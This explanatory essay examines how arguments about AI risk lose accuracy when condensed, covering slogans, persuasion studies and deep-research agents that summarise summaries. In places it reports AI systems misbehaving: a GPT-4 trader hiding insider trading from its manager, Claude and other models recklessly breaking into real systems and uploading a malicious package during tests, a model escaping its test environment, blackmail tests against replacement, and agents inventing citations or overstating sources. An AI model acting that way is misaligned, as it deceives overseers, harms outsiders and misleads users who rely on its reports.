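### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a drone that had learned to attack air-defence sites. He said the drone earned points for destroying the sites, so it killed its human operator when the operator refused permission to attack. When trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published this as an account of a simulated test, and news outlets around the world repeated it. Some headlines left out or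 obscured the word "simulated", which made it seem that a person had died.

Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run, even in simulation. He added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The false claim was made before any journalist reported the story, so comparing the news reports with the Society's write-up would not have revealed it. The story illustrates a real difficulty in choosing what to reward, as the paperclip maximiser does, but it is not evidence that any system has behaved this way.

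### Can later evidence make an exaggerated claim true?

Later evidence can support a general claim that a writer once attached to a weak example, but it can't change what happened in that example. In late 2023, researchers at Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation, where it traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?* describes this as deception without an explicit prompt to deceive. The claim that GPT-4 can deceive people without being told to was then better supported than it had been in March, but it was still false that GPT-4 had come up with the idea of hiring someone on TaskRabbit.

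The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence because they affected outsiders whom the testers had not meant to involve. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

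Several companies' AI models have now harmed outsiders in ways their developers did not intend while pursuing a task, a possibility that sounded exaggerated in 2023. The incidents also weaken the argument that such behavior is only role-play, because Claude's instructions described a simulation and the intrusions were real anyway.

The 2026 cases do not support every earlier story about dangerous AI. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so they are poor evidence that models lie to get their way. They also don't show models fighting to avoid replacement, as in the blackmail tests. They don't prove that "the TaskRabbit story was right all along" either, because that story was about deception and these cases involved recklessness. The 2026 cases make a better argument when cited on their own, with the misconfiguration and the instructions about a simulation included.

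Headlines have already begun to simplify these cases. In September 2026, *The Indian Express* called Google's case the "first known breakout" by the company's AI. "Breakout" suggests that a model defeated its confinement. At least in Anthropic's four cases, the internet connection was already open, and the people who had set up the test were partly at fault.

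## Should alignment arguments be shortened for a wide audience at all?

An author who fears bad retellings can keep an argument out of places that shorten it, or write the short version first. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have defended both approaches. Writing the short version is usually better, because other people will shorten a public argument anyway. But short arguments about AI risk seem to change few minds, and one of the most successful short messages contains no argument.

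### Choose the channel or choose the words?

Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, argued for the first approach on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Fidelity means how much of an idea's detail a method of communication preserves. Vaughan judges a method by how many ideas it can cover, how deeply it can cover them, whether people in that setting are open to changing their minds, and whether the speaker gets feedback. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long private conversation does well.

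Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do a lot of good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their pay. Supporters had written at length about when this makes sense, but headlines reduced it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan worried that people who dislike a simplified version will not come back for the better one, so publicity could leave the movement with fewer supporters. This is plausible, but Vaughan did not measure how many people the simplified versions had put off.

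The Centre for Effective Altruism moved away from mass media, towards books, podcasts and meetings in person. Its advice in *Models of Community Building* is a little more flexible, since it also encourages people to think about how to keep nuance on any platform. In *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a social media trainer accepts the Fidelity Model but thinks organisations are wrong to stay off social media because of it. The trainer argues that if the people who know an idea best say nothing there, others will spread second-hand versions.

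In his 2019 LessWrong post *You Get About Five Words*, Raymond Arnold argued for choosing the words that a wide audience will share. The larger the group that has to act together, he argued, the less detail its members will share. Someone can spend a year explaining a plan to one colleague, which comes to about 4.3 million words. Ten people might read a few books' worth, a hundred might share several blog posts, and a thousand might share one post, while thousands of people share about five words.

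Arnold warned that all his numbers were "made up and/or sketchily sourced". But Daniel Filan pointed out in a review that the number is the easiest thing to remember, because the title includes "about five" without the warning. A commenter on *You have four words*, a copy of the post under an earlier title, objected that millions of people have read the Harry Potter books, so a large audience does not always need a short text.

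In *You get about.… how many words exactly?* (2026), Arnold limits the rule to people who are not yet motivated to make an effort. He guesses that the limit comes from working memory, which holds roughly four to seven items, and that an idea shrinks again when people combine it with their own ideas. "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" might become "AI will kill us" or "AI doom". Like Vaughan, he suggests using the few words to get people to read more. Unlike Vaughan, he expects a slogan to emerge in any case, so an author who does not provide one leaves the choice to whoever retells the argument.

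### A sentence that 350 people could sign

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its Statement on AI Risk. In 22 words, the signatories called for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people signed, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies, and that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message".

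An open letter two months earlier had attracted more signatures than the Statement, over 1,000, but few from the leading AI companies. The letter was longer and asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. The Statement got signatures that were harder to get, probably at least as much because it made no demand as because it was short. A chief executive could sign it without agreeing to stop anything.

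A single sentence is also easy to copy exactly. Columbia Journalism Review and Newser's *In 22 Words, Tech Leaders Warn of Colossal AI Risks* printed the statement in full, and pollsters later used it word for word as a survey question. In *AI #14*, a supportive newsletter writer was pleased that major outlets had focused on extinction. Even so, the claim became somewhat stronger on the first day, when Roose's opening sentence put AI risk "on a par with" the other two dangers rather than "alongside" them, as the signatories had.

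The drawback is that the Statement contains none of the premises of an alignment argument. A signatory might expect a misaligned system to seize power or a terrorist to use AI to design a virus, and might put the risk at 1% or 50%. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, asked why he had signed, told Fortune (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023) that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years ago and he hoped it might address one of these challenges in time. That is a sensible reason to sign, but it is not an argument about AI. Sceptics have no premise to reject, so they can only question the signatories' judgement or motives. The Statement is well suited to the aim given in the Center's preface, which was to "open up discussion".

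### Rewriting an argument for lay readers

There is room for a paragraph or two between a slogan and a full report. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* (2024; "Yud" is Yudkowsky) criticizes writers of such paragraphs mainly for shortening the text of an expert argument without thinking enough about which information a newcomer needs.

Two of the essay's three examples come from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), which reduces each argument to a few short premises with counterarguments below. The first failure is not adapting the concepts to newcomers. One premise contained so many ideas that a newcomer might understand every word and still miss the meaning. The essay replaces it with an argument in smaller steps. People have mostly understood the technology they build, but machine learning produces systems whose behaviour they often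 cannot explain. Such systems could easily act in unwanted ways, with potentially catastrophic results if they were powerful.

The essay also includes a version by Claude, which is simpler in places but concludes that the problems could be "really big and harmful" rather than "catastrophic". Simplifying the language therefore also weakened the conclusion.

The second failure is keeping distracting information. A poster for the campaign group PauseAI contrasted a narrow AI that learns chess with a general one that builds a chess AI and uses it as a tool. One reader took this to mean that a general AI is one that makes chess AIs, when the important difference is that a general AI can do many kinds of task.

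The third failure is that the rewrite doesn't sound human. Grace and Young compared people to an orangutan that uses a stick to "control juice" while humans control the orangutan, and asked if orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The rewrite uses chimpanzees and asks whether they are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

The rewrite is easier to read, but one commenter preferred the original question because it makes people think about inventing something more powerful than themselves. Losing that matters because people have a choice about AI, unlike chimpanzees, who had none about humans. Another commenter thought the comparison gives no evidence about AI in either version, because apes did not design humans.

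A third suggested arguing instead that AI would free dictators from needing anyone's cooperation, because people would find this easier to believe and it might lead to the same policies. This would replace the alignment argument with a different one, and a reader persuaded by it could reasonably support a trustworthy government building the system that the original argument warns about.

### Do short arguments change people's minds?

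The essay's advice is, by its own account, based on instinct and conversations. Grace and Young, by contrast, tested their summaries in a poll reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the probability again.

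In the main round, 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% did not change it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between raising and lowering about 6% of the time. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Asking readers whether a short argument is compelling is therefore a poor way to choose one.

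In an early round that included the counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Including objections makes a summary fairer, but it can evidently cancel the small effect of a short argument. The sample is too small to show which objections did this, or whether any objections would have done the same.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter suggested this was because it cited experts who put the probability of extinction at about 5%, while the participants' own average was already 24% (median 11%). An accurate figure could therefore have lowered their estimates.

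Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) also suggests that appeals to authority have limits. In its focus groups, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of a real incident, involving the company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants then found catastrophic risk much more plausible. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. Still, the Statement depends almost entirely on who signed it, and both results suggest that the signatories' authority persuades the public less than it persuades reporters.

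Advocates disagree about whether to mention extinction to the public at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which were the most and least compelling. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes, and jobs ranked first. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to create demand for regulation. But a message can rank last and still have an effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people and found that headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about it without reducing concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such headlines might still draw funding or regulators' attention away from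 those harms.

Longer material seems to move people more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people read excerpts from three articles about severe AI risks. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI, the claim closest to an alignment argument, was inconclusive, so the reading changed general attitudes more clearly than views on that claim. In the rest of the study, describing AI in human terms made little difference.

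*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, which had a short talk, a conversation that included counterarguments, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of existential risk from AI, assuming companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

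This fits the fidelity model, since such an event offers depth and feedback. But the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. These studies also measured agreement or concern. None was designed to test whether people could restate the argument afterwards, so they can't show that a longer format gave people a more accurate version of it.

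### Can parables carry the argument?

The Harvard talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue for the claim in the title and for a halt to development. The title is slightly longer than Arnold's limit and keeps the argument's condition, though "it" needs explaining. Trippenbach and colleagues think such a blunt message may make people defensive, but they infer this from research on reminders of death.

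Critics on LessWrong have disputed whether the book's comparison between AI training and natural selection can support its conclusion. Paul Christiano had earlier argued that animal breeding is a closer comparison because developers shape a system deliberately. He thought people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least across the range of behaviour seen in humans today. One critic could find no answer to this argument in the book's online resources.

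A MIRI staff member, giving a personal view that neither author had approved, replied that breeding controls only the traits that breeders select for. People wanted pugs and bulldogs but not their breathing problems, and the staff member said AI systems have many more ways to go wrong. Another critic answered that the real question is how neural networks generalise from their training data, and that there is evidence they favour simple solutions. This critic worried that people who write allegories for a mass audience may have no time left for the explanation that would convince specialists.

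MIRI argues that the book is for people outside the field, and that refining arguments for insiders takes time away from warning everyone else. The second critic partly agrees. He accepts that the danger is real, and gave the book to two mathematics professors because he had room to tell them only that. But he objects to using the analogy to settle a technical question. He is right, because an analogy can introduce an argument but can't settle whether the two cases are alike.

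### Which version suits which reader?

Vaughan's approach suits people who have to act on individual premises. An official choosing between a pause and a testing requirement needs to know whether the danger comes from strong incentives, the difficulty of alignment, or both. Many AI researchers may need the long version too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because people who doubt the danger have less reason to read about it, in which case reading more might not worry them.

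A one-sentence statement suits a group that wants to show how many people share a concern. It works poorly for persuading a sceptic or choosing a policy. Readers who will spend a few minutes need something like the lay essay's rewrites, preferably with a real incident and an accurate description of its conditions.

Arnold's advice suits any argument that will spread beyond its author's control, which includes most public ones. "Advanced AI might seek power" is only five words long and keeps a hedge that "AI will want power" loses. Hedges are among the first things lost when an argument is repeatedly condensed, so the author should also link to the full argument and avoid any slogan that would badly mislead without its hedge.

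Both Vaughan and Arnold assumed that nobody can have a long conversation with thousands of people, but chatbots have weakened that assumption. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025) presents a chatbot that argues the case for AI risk and answers each person's objections. Its defender says that the chatbot sticks to the actual arguments in most conversations, but admits that it makes up links and some details of surveys. A commenter asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. A chatbot can give every reader the feedback that Vaughan wanted, but the reader then depends on the model's version of the argument and may never see the author's.

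## What goes wrong when AI systems build research reviews from summaries of summaries?

The large AI companies all offer a deep research agent, a language model that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. If someone asks one to review the arguments about AI risk, the arguments pass through a transmission chain inside a single program. Several models, or several copies of one, each condense what the previous one wrote, and the model that writes the final text may have received none of the original documents.

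### Five steps from a source to a sentence

Suppose an agent is reviewing research on how likely power-seeking AI is to cause a catastrophe, and Carlsmith's report is one of the sources it should use. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the agent's search tool returns a title, a web address and a short excerpt for each result, and how the agent must make a separate request to read the page. Agents often skip that second step. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or about 95 words. An excerpt that short might contain Carlsmith's 5% estimate or a list of his premises, but probably not the premises with their probabilities and conditions.

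If the agent does open the page, a smaller model may summarise it first. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in three open-source systems. In one of them, MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano writes the summary. It receives at most 50,000 characters, roughly 8,000 words, so it would get only the opening of a report as long as Carlsmith's. It also doesn't receive the user's question, so it can't select details for their relevance to that question. A summariser that reasons about the page before writing may also misreport it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned first in tests by Zahraei and colleagues, it faithfully reported only 10.3% of the research-style documents whose claims it disagreed with.

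The third step is the sub-agent's report. An orchestrator agent divides the question among several researcher agents, and each sends back notes that merge several pages. At this step, facts can end up attached to the wrong source. In one note that Hirsch and colleagues print, a researcher agent cited a press release for a company's $1 billion investment in AI and added that this was about 0.5% of the company's annual fee income. The percentage came from other documents that the note didn't cite.

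Long jobs also produce more text than a model can take in at once. Many systems then replace the earlier material with a summary. When the text reaches the limit again, they summarize that summary together with the new material, so each set of notes condenses the one before. After a few rounds, even a model that once read Carlsmith's premises is working only from its own notes on them.

Finally, the orchestrator writes the report from whatever has reached it. It can drop a citation that was correct in the notes, or keep the citation but change the claim. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cite a note by its internal code number, which is meaningless to the reader.

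### Where the errors enter

Hirsch and colleagues compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the material did not fully support it, or if its citations did not cover what it drew on. Each cell in the table gives the share of mistakes among 110 to 200 sampled sentences or excerpts.

| Stage | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
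|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not measured |
| Summary of search results | 62.0% (several pages at once) | 0.9% (one page) | 14.9% (one page) |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft chapters by a separate reporter | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents were fairly reliable when they condensed one page but much less reliable when they merged several. Most of the mistakes in AI-Q's research notes (79%) were unsupported content rather than missing citations. A model made these judgements, and its labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the large differences in the table are more trustworthy than the exact figures.

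The team traced faulty sentences in AI-Q's final reports back to their source and attributed 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator. But the tracing works backwards from the report and stops at the first fault. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then leaves it uncited, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The tracing therefore probably undercounts earlier errors.

The team also removed a step by replacing the researchers' notes with excerpts from the pages those notes cited. In a larger set of 50 reports, this raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%, a modest gain with standard errors of about four points.

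### How accurate are the citations?

Readers who check only that a citation leads to a real, relevant page can miss that the page doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. The leading companies' models gave working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time.

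Those figures may be too harsh. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, if the page did not mention it, or if the judging model could not tell whether the page supported it. The method also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not apply to all of them. The method could also be too lenient. If a report gave Carlsmith's conditional 40% as his overall estimate, the link would work and 40% would appear on the page, so the judging model could pass the claim without checking that the figure was conditional.

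When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Singha Roy and colleagues, however, found almost no link within a given system between the number of documents a report cited and how far its conclusions went beyond those documents. They did not vary the amount of searching, so the two results may be compatible.

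Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten AI systems and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses the systems cited were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. The researchers count these addresses as invented, although a real page that nobody archived would look the same. The rate was higher for the two deep research agents than for ordinary chatbots with search (10.7% against 4.8%), mostly because of Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.

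Models seem to cite sources more faithfully when they open the page instead of relying on excerpts. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), 6.4% of answers based on excerpts alone had unfaithful citations, compared with 2.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. The models chose when to open a page, so the two groups of questions may have differed. Short excerpts can also work well if the system selects them carefully. The system in *CORE* (2026) retrieves whole passages, judges their relevance and passes on only the best snippet from each. It answered more accurately than two rivals in every comparison. However, its test questions had known answers in fixed collections of text, and a fact fits in a snippet more easily than an argument, whose conditions may be many pages from its conclusion.

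According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole path from a claim to its citation, to the cited passage, to the reliability of the source.

### What a chain of notes loses

None of these studies separates the harm of condensing a text once from the harm of condensing it repeatedly. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, 2026) separates the two for handoffs, in which one agent passes unfinished work to another through a written note.

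Liu built 56 small text games, called worlds, whose rules the player has to work out. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, one button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but nothing on the screen explains this. Each attempt, called a life, earns 0 to 5 marks. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 0.6% of lives with no information about the rules and in 95.8% with a 300-character statement of them. So 300 characters are enough to state the rules in a form that models can use.

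In the main experiment, eight agents played one life each. Each received only a 300-character note from the previous agent, then wrote a new note based on that note and its own life. Liu compared this chain with a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything. All six models did worse in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain scored about as well as the single agent had on its fourth life.

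The chain differs from the single agent in three ways, because the player changes, the past shrinks to 300 characters, and each note builds on an earlier note. Liu added two more chains to separate these effects. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, agents still played from a 300-character note, but whoever wrote the note could read the complete record. The loss then splits exactly:

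*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

*M*, *F*, *C* and *R* are average scores. *M* is for the single agent with its memory, *F* is for the chain that passes on the full record, *C* is for the chain whose notes come from the full record, and *R* is for the ordinary chain. The table shows each part in marks, on the ten worlds where each model lost most.

| Part of the loss | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Terra |
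|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent (*M* − *F*) | −0.05 | −0.49 | 0.30 |
| Compressing once (*F* − *C*) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Compressing repeatedly (*C* − *R*) | 1.82 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Whole loss (*M* − *R*) | 2.59 | 1.31 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent caused no measurable loss, and Astra's newcomers did slightly better than the agent that had been there throughout. Compressing the record once caused some loss, and compressing it repeatedly caused more for Sol and Astra. Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of Sol's loss and 82% of Astra's.

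An agent that read only the abstract of Liu's paper would overstate the result. The abstract gives "70% to 82%" as the share of lost marks that models recovered, but omits that this range applies to the two strongest models on their worst worlds. Terra recovered only 40%. Across all 56 worlds, Sol recovered 61% (0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost).

Telling the writer to take better notes hardly helped. On its ten worst worlds, Sol's ordinary chain scored 1.65, compared with 3.47 when the writer could read the full record. The chain scored 1.98 when Liu asked each writer to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when the note had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Longer notes did help. At 1,500 characters, the ordinary chain scored 3.83, probably because the notes had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

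Liu's explanation is that a note contains what its writer has worked out so far. If a rule takes several lives to discover, the early clues look unimportant, so the writer leaves them out and the next agent can't compare them with its own. The losses fit this explanation. The chain lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) on worlds that Sol could solve within two lives, but lost 1.01 marks on worlds that Sol solved after the fourth life or not at all.

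### Is reviewing arguments like learning hidden rules?

An agent summarizing one source can leave out a detail that matters only when the source is compared with another. Suppose an agent reads AI Impacts' 2022 survey and notes that half of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction. A second agent reads the 2023 survey and finds medians of 5% and 10% for differently worded questions. It can't tell which wording the note refers to, because the first agent had no reason to think the wording mattered. The second agent could check if it had the 2022 survey itself.

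Liu's experiment and a research review are less alike when a single source states its whole argument. Carlsmith lists his premises and gives each a probability, so a reader can understand them in one pass, as in the worlds where Liu's chain lost almost nothing. Losing a life in those worlds can also reveal a wrong note, but a reviewer gets no such signal. Liu does not claim the size of the loss carries over to real work. For a review of alignment arguments, the most reasonable prediction is that repeated condensing damages comparisons between sources more than accounts of single sources.

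### Do stronger models correct errors or copy them?

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested relays that required no shortening. At each of six steps, a model rewrote a complete brief containing twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions. The study compared five formats, from free prose to JSON, which stores information under labelled headings. With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format, and none were lost in ordinary prose when the model was told to keep every fact. With a very small model, between 61% and 82% survived. That model lost a fifth of the facts when it first converted the brief to JSON, but fewer than five percentage points after that.

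The library chain described earlier lost two thirds of the details, but the instruction there was to share the important parts. A good model can evidently repeat a text many times without degrading it, and problems start when it must decide what to leave out.

Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. Three steps later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and correct names survived about as often. The error did no detectable damage to the other facts. Zeng ran this test only on the small model, and nothing in the brief showed which name was right, so even a perfect reader could not have corrected it.

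Liu's notes give better evidence about strong models, because each writer had just played a life that might expose a false rule. False rules made up only 4% to 6% of the facts in late notes, but the models repeated the ones they inherited far more often than they corrected them. Sol repeated an inherited false rule in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. For Astra, the figures were 49% and 20%.

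### When the source is already a summary

Paywalls often leave an agent with only the abstract of a paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion stated the main result in about 14,000 articles. In six of the eight journals, the discussion made the weakest claim. In the other two, which cover the humanities and the social sciences, the three sections made claims of similar strength.

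In most fields, an agent that reads only abstracts would therefore tend to be overconfident. This is an inference, because Thelwall did not test any summaries. The ratings also come from one model and cover only one publisher's journals, and the model was given the whole article when it rated the abstract.

Abstracts in machine learning, where much of the evidence about AI risk appears, have also become less cautious. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) compared papers from four leading conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Use of hedges such as "may", "might" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while use of assertive words such as "prove" and "show" barely changed. At the average abstract length, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

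Jang and colleagues consider the fall in hedging consistent with language models removing caution from people's drafts, but they did not identify which abstracts a model had edited. They cite an estimate that models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If the share was similar in their sample and the other abstracts kept their old style, the modified ones would need to contain almost no hedges to explain the whole fall. The share may have been higher in machine learning, or by 2025. Some of the fall may also have other causes, since Thelwall cites a study that found hedging declined in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021, mostly before such tools existed. Counting words also can't show whether the lost hedges were needed.

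### How summaries return as sources and training data

A public web page includes an AI-generated abstract of Carlsmith's report, and the abstract describes the risk as "currently low." A search tool could return that sentence without the label saying that a model wrote it. An agent that read only the excerpt would then report "low" as Carlsmith's view. If someone posted the agent's review online, the next agent would find the claim on two pages and might treat them as independent confirmation, although the review took the claim from the abstract.

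Singha Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which one misleading document led research agents to false conclusions in their final reports. A false note can similarly mislead an agent that keeps notes between tasks. Liu cites studies in which agents copied a wrong record into later tasks, and in which a stored conclusion influenced the observations that then seemed to confirm it.

Model-written summaries can also end up in the training data of later models. The earlier example with two versions of an argument shows when this would strengthen the bias towards the familiar version. When messages were often vague, listeners who always adopted the more probable version turned an 80% expectation of the familiar version into a 92% share. A model trained on what they wrote might start with an expectation of about 92%, making it even quicker to read a careful sentence as the familiar version.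 If listeners instead chose versions in proportion to their probability, training on their texts would leave the expectation at 80%. The original documents also stay in the training data, which should slow any drift. None of these studies measured this loop for arguments about AI risk.

### The case for using agents anyway

Agents can easily reread every source for every draft, which gives them a great advantage over human reviewers, who rarely do. Psychologists, for example, relied on Bartlett's summaries of his own book. An agent can also hand another agent everything it has read, which a human colleague couldn't absorb in minutes. Liu's new agents, given the full record, did at least as well as the agent that had produced it, apart from a small and uncertain loss for Terra.

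Singha Roy and colleagues tested what happens when agents use this advantage. They gave two models the full text of the documents cited in the models' earlier reports, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of main conclusions that were materially too strong.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
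| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions worked best when the model had the evidence it needed to follow them. Liu's instructions may have had so little effect because the writers had only the previous note and one life to work from. The improved reports mostly kept the same conclusions but added the missing limits.

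An agent may not need every document in view while it writes. In another test, Singha Roy and colleagues had the models revise their reports using either the full documents or passages that other agents had extracted from them, for and against each claim. The passages took up a tenth to a fifth of the space and improved the reports' quality scores at least as much as the full documents did. These passages are also condensations, but an agent extracted each one directly from the source to check a specific claim.

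Rao and colleagues tried an even simpler check. They gave three models a tool for testing web addresses, and the share of dead links in the models' answers fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. The tool shows only that a page exists, not that it supports the claim.

Most of these remedies depend on the agent opening its sources, and by default Sonnet 5 opened one in fifty. Even with full documents and instructions, a quarter of its main conclusions were too strong. If a source is itself an abstract or another model's summary, the agent can reread it to recover details it contains, but not those its writer left out.

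## How can you check whether a condensed argument is still the same argument?

Few people have time to compare every summary they read with its source, so researchers have built automatic checks. Most of these test the summary's claims one at a time, check whether the same questions can be answered the same way from both texts, or score the summary against a checklist. They are better at detecting wrong facts than broken arguments, and a summary can break an argument while keeping every fact correct.

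### Testing one claim at a time

In a claim-by-claim check, a program splits the summary into short statements, such as "Carlsmith's estimate is about 5%". A language model then decides whether the source supports each one, and the score is the share that pass.

Many of these tools can't process a long report at once. In a common workaround, the program finds the source passages most similar to each summary sentence, scores the sentence against each one, and keeps the highest score. A claim can therefore pass because one passage states it, even if another passage limits it. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) uses this workaround and tests six tools. Rewording summaries without changing their meaning shifted the scores of all six. The tools were also less reliable on claims that resemble many parts of the source,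 as a report's main conclusion often does.

Claim-by-claim checks can also give high scores to invented claims. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, the best automatic score correlated only 0.30 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was weakest on unsupported claims. A sentence with an invented explanation of how a drug works could score well because nothing in the trial record contradicted it.

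A missing premise is harder still to detect, because an omission leaves no text to test. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability. If the probability barely changes, the summary probably omits the fact. On 80 pairs of summaries, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

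Testing claims separately also misses the links between them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had a model retell summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order. In their example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the retelling puts Amy going out with John first, that seems to have provoked the violence, although each event still happened. A claim-by-claim tool scored 50 out of 100 at telling the true versions from the false ones, which is no better than guessing. The best result, 64, came from GPT-4o mini judging the whole text. Current models may do better, but a tool that checks each claim alone cannot detect a change in order.

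A summary can also give a misleading overall impression even if each of its claims matches the original. For example, it could accurately report every reason for alarm in Carlsmith's report but leave out his reasons for doubt, such as his expectation that smaller failures would give people warning.

### Asking both texts the same questions

*QFS-Composer* (2026) describes two tools that use questions to check a summary against its source. QAGS picks out names and similar items in the summary, generates questions that have them as answers, and checks whether the source gives the same answers. QuestEval also generates questions from the source. It can catch omissions because it lowers the summary's score when the summary doesn't answer an important question.

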